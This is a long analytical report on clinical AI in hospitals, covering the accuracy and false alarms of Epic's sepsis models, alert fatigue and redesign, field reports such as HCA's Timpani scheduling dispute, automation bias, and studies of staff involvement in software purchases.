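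A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that an alert is good. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) examines a deep-learning model that identifies hospital patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors can discuss the goals of care with them. Doctors disagreed with only 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they answered. Yet their agreement predicted death within 30 days only slightly better than chance, about as well as raising the alert threshold. Still, patients were much more likely to get a documented conversation or a palliative care referral when the doctor had agreed with the alert.

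### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

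Patient Safety Solutions, a hospital safety website, gives the results as 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. For 1,000 patients, these figures give the following:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
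| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model correctly flags 33% of them, or 23. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 158. So 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 13%, or roughly one in eight. The study's own counts support this, as 843 of the 6,971 patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, or 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis.

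Most of the alerts are wrong largely because sepsis is uncommon. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would raise 66 correct alerts and 136 false ones, so a third of its alerts would be right. Sensitivity has less effect on this share. Even if the model caught all 70 cases in the original group, its 158 false alarms would leave only 31% of alerts correct. For half of the alerts in that group to be correct at its current sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 97.5%.

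The one-in-eight figure also counts each patient only once. If staff reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Many of the correct alerts were of little use to staff. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so there was about one useful alert for every 38 patients flagged.

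The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reported that the model did no better than chance when researchers tested it using only data from before patients had tests or treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score that was supposed to alert the doctor to it.

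Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers replied that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's reliance on billing codes was imprecise. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also argued that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the two-thirds of cases that the model already missed.

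A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for 922,754 patients and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Version 2

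Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis cases per 1,000 visits | Specificity | Correct alerts |
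|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1's alerts were correct only 7% to 14% of the time. Version 2 also performed fairly well on predictions made before clinicians began to suspect sepsis, but at least 74% of its alerts were false.

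Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alerts was correct there than at Michigan, so prevalence alone doesn't explain how often alerts are correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay.

Over a whole stay, staff would evaluate four to eight alerts per sepsis case. If they looked only for sepsis within the next 12 hours, they would evaluate 21 to 35 per case. Suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one cut the volume substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

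Other evaluations of version 2 also found many false alarms. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. At the threshold the paper highlighted, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. The results depended on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition most common in research, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, compared with 1.2% under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of flags were correct when each patient counted once, but only 4% when every prediction counted.

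In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to the pooled results by saying that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models. It cited the four-system study as independent validation of its current sepsis model, and said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. The studies did mostly cover first-generation models, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, by Epic's count.

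An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If checking a patient takes five minutes and staff must check eight patients to find one case, they spend 40 minutes per case found, which may be worthwhile for a disease as dangerous as sepsis. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. That figure isn't specific to Epic's models, and Wong and colleagues note that the reported accuracy of other systems, including the one from Johns Hopkins, has generally been better.

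### What staff could have changed before the purchase

Front-line users could have had a say in the threshold, since Becker's Hospital Review quotes Epic as saying that each organisation chooses its own. A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold, because the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. Each has to decide how many missed cases it will accept to avoid a given number of false alarms. A statistician can calculate that trade-off, but the nurses who answer the alerts know how much each false alarm disrupts their work.

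Front-line staff could also have said who should get the alert and when. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert telling hospital doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, which appeared if a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished checking them. Any pharmacist on the panel could probably have predicted this clash. Another version of the alert reached outpatient doctors who had only opened the record. Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly traced fatigue to alerts that came at the wrong time or didn't suit people's roles, as well as to the number of alerts.

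Asking staff whether an alert should interrupt them is less likely to settle the question. The nurses who wanted pop-ups for the deterioration score did so because its icons were easy to miss, but pop-ups would have interrupted them more without producing the score any earlier.

A trial in silent mode was the most useful thing staff could have demanded. Mass General Brigham ran one for more than five months before considering whether to use version 2, and learned, without interrupting anybody, how many false flags to expect. Hospitals commonly skip local validation of sepsis tools. Nurses can refuse to support a purchase until someone has measured the tool's specificity on their hospital's patients, since they can't judge it from a vendor's demonstration.

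A staff panel could not have made sepsis more common, improved the model or controlled outside events. For example, Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Epic sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though there were fewer patients. Staff could have rejected the model, which is the only way to eliminate all its false alarms, but they would also have lost its correct alerts.

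### Redesigning and withdrawing alerts

Hospitals can also improve alerts after purchase. One US maternity unit audited its automated early warnings and found that too many were unnecessary or came from faulty readings. It then required at least two abnormal signs to trigger an alert and a 30-minute gap before the next. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports that nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts over two years. (The paper gives an average of 7.2 alerts a day, but 2,643 over two years is 3.6.) In 52% of cases the nurse recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way, so even after the changes, alerts often gave staff no new information.

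Parkview Health, a US hospital group, reviewed its alerts and retired those that didn't change what clinicians did. Interruptive alerts fell by about 25%, or more than 100,000 a month, according to show notes from SeamlessMD, a software company that interviewed Hasan Ahmad, a doctor who helps run Parkview's clinical IT. By those figures, roughly 300,000 interruptions a month remained.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger cut in alerts at an unnamed academic centre. Doctors there received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which reduced the volume by 75%. That would leave about 12 alerts per admission, and at least two-thirds of those were probably still insignificant, since only about four of the original 48 were significant.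 The account is second-hand, so its numbers deserve some caution.

It is less clear how much front-line users contributed to these repairs. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes a project, led by nursing informatics specialists, that reduced interruptive alerts for nurses by finding ones to retire or redesign. These specialists may work closely with ward staff but not on the ward themselves. None of these projects had a comparison hospital that redesigned its alerts without involving front-line staff, so the gains may have come simply from someone reviewing the alert logs.

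### How much depends on who chose the tool

Most false alarms in sepsis prediction occur because sepsis is rare and the models are limited. Moving from version 1 to version 2, with local training, roughly doubled the share of alerts that were correct, but about three in four were still false at the best sites. A purchasing panel made up of the hospital's best nurses would have faced the same problem.

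Who buys the system probably has more effect on how much disruption each false alarm causes. Settings determine whether an alert repeats every few hours, reaches a nurse who can't act on it or blocks the screen, and the New York results suggest that repetition alone reduces attention considerably. Hospitals can change many of these settings after the purchase, so staff who had no say in it could still fix much of the damage if the hospital gave them the authority.

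Caution stops many hospitals from doing that. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* explains that designers often favour sensitivity over specificity because wrongly dismissing a warning can have serious consequences. According to Ahmad, nobody gets into trouble over an alert that appears too often, but everyone imagines the worst case when one is switched off. Fear of legal liability presumably adds to this caution, but none of these studies measured its effect.

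Doctors disagree about which alerts a hospital can safely remove, and a nurse on the committee may be as afraid as any executive to delete a warning that might have saved somebody. But nurses know which alerts their colleagues already ignore, and patients get no protection from an alert that nobody reads.

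## Field reports on clinical AI in use

Alert logs don't record what happens away from the screen. Interviews, fieldwork on wards and press investigations cover some of this. They describe staff bypassing a tool, following it when it is wrong, and using tools the hospital hasn't approved.

These reports are good evidence that a problem can happen, but they give little indication of how often it does. Reporters and researchers usually go where people are complaining, and nobody counts the shifts on which the same software worked normally, so five alarming stories could reflect a weekly problem or a very rare one.

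Many of the witnesses are also parties to labour disputes. National Nurses United, whose members make many of the complaints, is far more adversarial about AI than most US unions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*. When nurses at Kaiser Permanente complained about AI in July 2026, their union was starting to negotiate a contract for 25,000 of them, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026). Hospitals and vendors also have money and reputations at stake, so the most reliable facts are those that both sides accept.

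### Bypassing the tool

In one of the earliest field studies of clinical AI, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They reported the study in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google had developed software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses in Thai clinics already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, but patients could wait weeks for a result that the software could give in minutes.

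The software rejected photographs that were too poor to grade. This was a sensible precaution, but few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, and 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months were rejected. Under the study's rules, those patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the picture was readable. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Nurses retook photographs to get a result, and some discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the patients to make a pointless journey. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist looked at the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

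The study documents wasted time and unnecessary referrals but no injuries. The nurses hadn't chosen the software, and involving them earlier would very probably have caught the fault, because they could have told the developers that the room was bright and the connection slow.

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses kept doctors from bypassing Sepsis Watch, a tool introduced in the emergency department in 2018. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team monitored the software's scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk of sepsis. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, found that the phone call was the hard part, because a nurse who had not seen the patient had to pass on a computer's warning to a busy doctor who had. The nurses learned to read the patient's chart before calling, to choose their moment and to word the warning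 so that the doctor didn't take it as an accusation.

Duke built Sepsis Watch itself, and *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team worked with front-line clinicians during the design. The tool still created extra work, some of which became clear only when nurses began making the calls. Neither study tests whether patients fared better, so Sepsis Watch is evidence about what it takes to get a tool used.

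UC Davis Health in California had less success with the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. It introduced the device in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, asked for a formal discussion before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says managers had few clear answers.

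Managers told the nurses that the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that the early signs are drowsiness, slurred speech and poor balance, which it doesn't measure. On the ward, the alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often found nothing when she followed them up.

UC Davis Health dropped the device after a pilot of about a year. Beebe says nurses spotted the sickest patients much faster than the device did, while the hospital says the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. This is one of the stronger cases because the two sides broadly agree, though it includes no report of harm to a patient. Listening to the nurses would probably have exposed the weakness of the stroke claim before any patient wore a sensor. But whether the alerts improved on the existing monitors had to be measured, and the hospital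 ran a pilot and acted on the result.

Some staff aren't allowed to bypass alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. The hospital requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are more accurate than those of the Epic sepsis models, so the rule may be a bigger problem than the software. Kaiser Permanente says that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

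### Following the tool when it is wrong

*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a 2025 Associated Press article carried by the Indianapolis Business Journal, describes a dangerous instruction given to Adam Hart, a nurse who was working in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid straight away. Hart then realised that the patient was on dialysis. Failing kidneys can't clear a sudden load of fluid, which can end up in the lungs. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a doctor intervened.

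Hart gave Scientific American a slightly different version. The Associated Press reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluid, while Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American adds that Hart refused the order. Both accounts rest on Hart's memory of an event some years ago. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

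The patient came to no reported harm, so this was a near miss. It is also unclear whether the software was wrong, because the woman's dangerously low blood pressure fits sepsis and neither account gives her final diagnosis. The more obvious fault was a protocol that turned a flag into an order, with no effective exception for kidney failure. An emergency nurse or a kidney specialist who reviewed the protocol would probably have raised dialysis. Such a review would not have required changing who bought the software, and neither account identifies the buyer. The person who insisted on following the protocol was also a nurse, which makes this an awkward example of managers overruling bedside staff.

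Staff sometimes follow an output because they can't change it, as many nurses reported in a 2024 survey by National Nurses United. The union has also described software that reads nurses' notes every four to five hours to predict how many staff the next shift will need. Nurses often write their notes late because they attend to patients first. Some treatments also need far more attention than the record shows, such as continuous bladder irrigation, which requires a nurse to return to the room repeatedly. The software could therefore underestimate a ward's workload most when its nurses are too busy to write notes.

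In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, an intensive care nurse made a related complaint about software that scored patients "on a scale of one to infinity". Nobody understood the score, so nurses could no longer cite a number when arguing that a patient needed one nurse's full attention. These accounts allege that patients were less safe but don't show it. Nurses could have tested the claim before the purchase by scoring a few weeks of past shifts and comparing the results with the charge nurse's judgment at the time.

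Field reports can't establish whether a clinician would have got the answer right without the tool, but an experiment can come closer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice, which was free of errors for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the cases for the other.

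The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). Half the cases were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points overall would be about 23 points on the cases with errors.

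Some of that gap may come from the correct advice the comparison group received, rather than from over-reliance. A group with no AI would have shown how the doctors did unaided. The doctors also worked from written cases with no patient to examine, whereas Hart changed his mind when he saw a catheter. But the result suggests that training alone doesn't stop doctors from being misled by a confident wrong answer. Helping to choose the chatbot wouldn't obviously have protected them either, since nobody on a purchasing panel can know in advance what mistakes it will make.

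The same problem arises with AI that drafts notes. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* reports on an analysis by researchers at Columbia University School of Nursing, who warned of invented content and racial bias in AI scribes. Because the tools count as administrative software, not medical devices, nurses remain legally responsible for checking and co-signing the drafts, but they have reason to read more quickly after signing many accurate ones.

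### The AI Now report and the dispute over Timpani

The most ambitious recent field report is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It lists the AI tools that nurses encounter in a typical day, then examines three: Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. Wells and Park argue that hospitals are adding AI to nursing quickly, haphazardly and with little openness, and that nurses often get no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

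The evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, plus a workshop of about 60 nurses, as the Chinese news service Gelonghui reported. Eight groups of 16 people average two each, so these were closer to joint interviews. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to tell how common the experiences are or to compare types of hospital. (The report opens with a day in the life of a nurse called Susan, who is a composite and not a case.)

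Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, agrees with the unions that hospitals leave nurses out. He told Scientific American that this "happens all the time". He admitted that he had staffed his own data-science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected.

Timpani has become the most contested of the three tools. HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed it with the data company Palantir and launched it in 2023. It assigns staff to shifts, so it isn't strictly clinical AI, but it affects how many nurses are on a ward and how experienced they are. Wired investigated it in autumn 2026, by which time roughly 130 of HCA's 190 locations used it. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises the findings.

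Nurses told Wired that Timpani routinely scheduled too few staff, or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, said she had asked for 50 specific shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. On some recent shifts, she said, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide these colleagues through milder cases. Nurses in the AI Now focus groups reported similar problems. One schedule gave a nurse six shifts in a row, a detail in the headline of El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Another left an intensive care unit severely short of staff.

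HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. It said it was a misrepresentation to claim that Timpani is meant to cut staffing at patients' expense, and that it keeps improving the tool in response to nurses' feedback. In response to the AI Now report, it said nobody can judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members. It also says Timpani has saved nurse managers a great deal of time, which the nurses don't appear to dispute.

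The reply about nursing leaders doesn't fully answer the complaint. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit the schedules at first, but that problem shifts now go to a central team at headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the nurses. Both accounts could be true if the leaders with the final say are in Nashville, or if local managers approve schedules they can't easily change. When a ward is short-staffed on a Sunday, it matters whether anyone in the building can change the schedule.

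HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of their "red days", the days they ask to have off. This doesn't contradict Retzloff's complaint, which concerns the shifts she asked to work. It is harder to reconcile with the account of Lee Barker, an HCA nurse and union leader in Missouri, who said that within a year essentially every nurse at the facility had had to work a red day. Suppose a nurse marks four red days a month, or 48 a year, and the software overrides 1% of them at random. Her chance of losing at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. For nearly every nurse to lose one, nurses there would need to mark far more red days, or the hospital's rate would have to be well above 1%. The 1% is an average across 130 sites, so the rate at one hospital could easily be that much higher.

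Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote that over 98% of Timpani's schedules include a mix of skill and experience. Depending on how HCA defines a mix, a shift with one veteran and four junior nurses might count. A better test would be whether patients on such shifts had more falls, infections or late treatments than patients on other shifts, but neither side has made that comparison. Barker claimed that workplace injuries rose in the first 12 months and that several colleagues resigned over the tool, but gave no figures, and either could have other causes.

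HCA says it did consult staff. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), the product's manager says his team began by asking colleagues what they wanted, starting at a hospital in Orlando. Nurses there asked for the right mix of experience on each shift, which Retzloff says is missing. The article quotes three hospital employees praising Timpani. Two of them draw up or review schedules as part of their jobs, and the tool saves them work. Diaz's *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (2026) also names HCA among the systems where workers shape AI investments.

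Timpani is therefore a poor example of a tool that a company designed without consulting anyone. But HCA has about 100,000 nurses, and the wishes of staff at one hospital, however sincerely HCA collected them, could not determine the schedules at 130 hospitals. Involving more staff earlier might have secured a local right to correct bad schedules, but it wouldn't have supplied more nurses. If a unit's budget covers too few, even a perfect scheduler will leave some shifts short, and nurses may blame the software for a decision people made about the budget.

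More evidence may come from legal proceedings. About 500 nurses at Barker's psychiatric centre have filed a grievance through their union. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and routinely deleted data needed to audit the tool. HCA had not responded in court when Wired published its report. If the allegation about deleted data is true, the records that could settle the dispute may no longer exist. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported on 1 December that nurses would demonstrate in Tampa the next day to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

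Lawsuits and leaked documents can reveal things that interviews don't, but they have limits. In Minnesota, a former leader at the Mayo Clinic alleges that the hospital pushed an AI tool with a 67% error rate past its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error. A tool with 67% false alerts would be doing better than most sepsis models, but no hospital should use one that makes a dangerous mistake in 67% of its written summaries. Wired saw internal documents from Rayus Radiology, an imaging chain, describing a scheduling tool that sometimes attached requests to the wrong patient or listed tests that the doctor hadn't ordered. Such documents are better evidence than recollections that the faults occurred, but Rayus disputes the broad characterisation, and the reported extracts don't show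 how often the faults happened.

### Using unapproved tools

Staff may also want AI that the hospital hasn't supplied. In January 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software to hospitals, published a survey of about 500 US clinicians and administrators. Around 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work, nearly 20% had used one, and about 10% had used one directly in patient care. The most common reason for using them was to work faster.

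The company benefits if hospitals worry about this and buy approved software instead. People may also hesitate to admit breaking the rules, which would make the figures for use too low. The 40% could be too high, because several respondents may have noticed the same colleague. Still, a survey is probably a better source here than hospital records, because the hospital's systems record nothing when a doctor on a night shift pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot on a personal phone.

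Harm would be equally hard to trace. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose and the doctor prescribes it, an incident report would probably describe a prescribing error and might never mention the chatbot. The survey measured use, not injuries, so it can't show how often this happens. The doctor also has no agreement with the company on how the company may use the patient's data.

Staff who use unapproved tools may have had little say in the approved ones. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30% of administrators said they helped to develop their organisation's AI policy, compared with 9% of those who provide care. That gap doesn't prove that exclusion drives people to use their own tools. Some would use them anyway, because they already know a chatbot from home and it may improve several times during a hospital contract.

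But a hospital can learn things from unapproved use that it can't learn from a vendor's demonstration. If half a ward is secretly using a chatbot to shorten discharge letters, the approved software isn't meeting a need. The hospital could ask staff what they use and why before it writes the requirements for its next purchase, though they would only answer honestly if they didn't risk punishment.

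## Trials and pooled studies of user involvement

Field reports often suggest that a hospital would have done better to ask its staff. Testing that idea requires comparing projects that involved users heavily with projects that involved them little or not at all. Most of these comparisons come from business software, where researchers have argued about user participation since the early 1980s. Fewer come from medicine, but some of those include deaths as an outcome.

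### Software projects in general

Organisations that commission software often involve its future users, for instance by asking them to describe their work or try out prototypes. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, pooled 82 studies of this practice and found it minimally to moderately beneficial, with a stronger effect on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They suspected that much of the effect on attitudes came from the emphasis that academics and consultants had put on participation. For example, a nurse who has heard for years that hospitals should consult nurses may think better of a system because she was consulted, even if her advice changed nothing.

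They also advised project leaders to design participation around its purpose. Users need to feel that the system matters to them if the aim is acceptance, while developers need to learn from users how the work is done if the aim is productivity.

*The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999), an earlier analysis of 25 studies, found a similar pattern. Participation had a moderate positive correlation with the quality of a system, how much people used it, how satisfied they were and its impact on the organisation, but a minimal correlation with its impact on the individual user. That is discouraging for hospitals, because whether nurses do their jobs better is probably the outcome closest to patient safety.

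*Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) combined data from 86 studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, correlations between how a project was run, including user participation, and how well it turned out ranged from −0.47 to 0.69. At the highest correlation, differences in how organisations ran their projects were associated with about 48% of the variation in success (0.69 squared). The negative correlation of −0.47 means that more participation or closer contact with users was associated with worse results.

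Of the 50 studies that examined this link, 47 were positive. However, Abelein and Paech collected only statistically significant correlations, so the count leaves out any study that found no relationship. They did class a study as negative if even one of its correlations was negative. They also write that no study linked participation with lower satisfaction, although they describe one from 1988 that did.

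Satisfaction was the most common measure of success, and people who helped to shape a system may rate it more highly for that reason. A 1996 study found four negative links between participation and outcomes such as finishing on time and within budget. Abelein and Paech thought this reasonable because participation uses project resources.

The largest of these analyses is Schermann and Merz (2018), *User participation in information systems projects*, which covers 226 studies and 42,330 projects. It tests a framework from Markus and Mao (2004), *Participation in Development and Implementation*, which noted that researchers disagreed about why participation might help. Some credited psychological buy-in, and others credited a better system. Schermann and Merz concluded that participation is necessary but not sufficient to improve a project's outcomes.

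A good correlation doesn't show that involving users is necessary, because many projects could still have succeeded without consulting them. Having 42,330 projects makes the estimate more precise but doesn't establish what caused what. An organisation with a generous budget and patient managers may be more likely both to involve users and to succeed.

Saleem (1996) argued in *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation* that the evidence didn't support the belief that participation is the key to success. Saleem thought part of the trouble was that studies measured participation but not how much influence users had. Under such a measure, a nurse who attends every meeting and a nurse who can veto a supplier would both count as participants. *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success* brought together 46 studies and still found the exact relationship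 between participation and success unclear.

These studies make it fairly likely that people who take part in a software project like the result more, and probably use it more. They provide little evidence about safety. Abelein and Paech's review measures success by satisfaction, ease of use, frequency of use, the quality of the system and its data, and whether the project finished on time and within budget. It also excludes research on developing health care products.

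### Three children's hospitals

Some hospital studies do measure deaths. The best-known ones look at computerised order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions and other orders into a computer instead of writing them on paper. Hospitals face many of the same problems when they introduce it as when they introduce AI.

The Children's Hospital in Pittsburgh installed a commercial system over six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the system had reduced mortality and found that the death rate had risen from 2.8% to 6.57%. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) puts the risk at more than three times its earlier level.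 The larger figure presumably allows for differences between the children admitted before and after the change, since 6.57 is only about 2.3 times 2.8.

Carr and First describe two effects that could have caused deaths. Doctors spent more time entering orders and had less time for their patients. Drugs also reached patients later, because the hospital now kept them in its pharmacy instead of at the bedside. That delay came as much from the storage decision as from the software, and an intensive care nurse would probably have objected if someone had shown her the plan.

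Other hospitals had better results. In 2006, Del Beccaro and colleagues found no association between order entry and higher mortality in a children's intensive care unit in Seattle, according to PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. In 2010, Longhurst and colleagues reported lower mortality after Stanford introduced similar software. These results suggest that order entry itself did not cause the rise in deaths in Pittsburgh. The rushed changeover and the new arrangements for drugs are the most likely causes.

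These possible causes remain unproven. Han and colleagues compared 13 months before the change with five months after it, according to PSNet's *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order* (2011). Five months can't cover every season, and children's wards fill up with chest infections in winter. Staff may also have spent most of those five months learning the system, so the rise in deaths might have faded. The three hospitals treated different children, and any other change at one of them during the same months could have affected its death rate.

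The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of involving staff, because nobody varied staff involvement while keeping everything else the same. A hospital can consult widely and then switch over in six days, or roll a system out slowly without involving anyone outside the IT department. Even doctors who had helped design the order screens in Pittsburgh might not have heard about the plan for the drugs.

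Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, looked for a more systematic way to trace results to causes. They examined 20 evaluations of electronic prescribing for children, one of which reported a rise in deaths. They listed each system's features and searched the papers' discussion sections for what the researchers had learned while introducing it. Then they compared these lists with the results to see what the successful systems had in common.

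The evidence was poor. One paper named the type of system without describing it, and very few formally studied how the system's introduction went. Sutcliffe and colleagues warn that a simple statistical comparison can mislead when there are several routes to success. For example, training might look useless if the projects that skipped it had recruited more experienced people. Involving nurses could look useless for the same reason if a hospital that consulted nobody had a project manager with ten years' experience on the ward.

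### CONCERN, an early-warning system built with nurses

The best trial of clinical AI that users helped to design tested CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses). Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to look in more often and write more in the EHR, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change much, and the model detects that pattern. Its inputs include how often nurses record and comment on vital signs, whether they give "as needed" drugs or withhold a dose, and the number and content of their notes. In *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) report that on past data the model performed about as well as a widely used score based on vital signs but flagged deterioration 42 hours earlier.

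Nurses and doctors helped shape the product through design sessions, focus groups and simulations. The developers chose logistic regression, a relatively transparent statistical method, both because clinicians in the focus groups wanted to understand the model and because the hospital's IT systems could run it. The score appears as a coloured icon in the patient list, and staff can click on it to see the factors behind the score. To limit alert fatigue, the developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. On a 30-bed ward, that means about one red patient and six or seven yellow ones.

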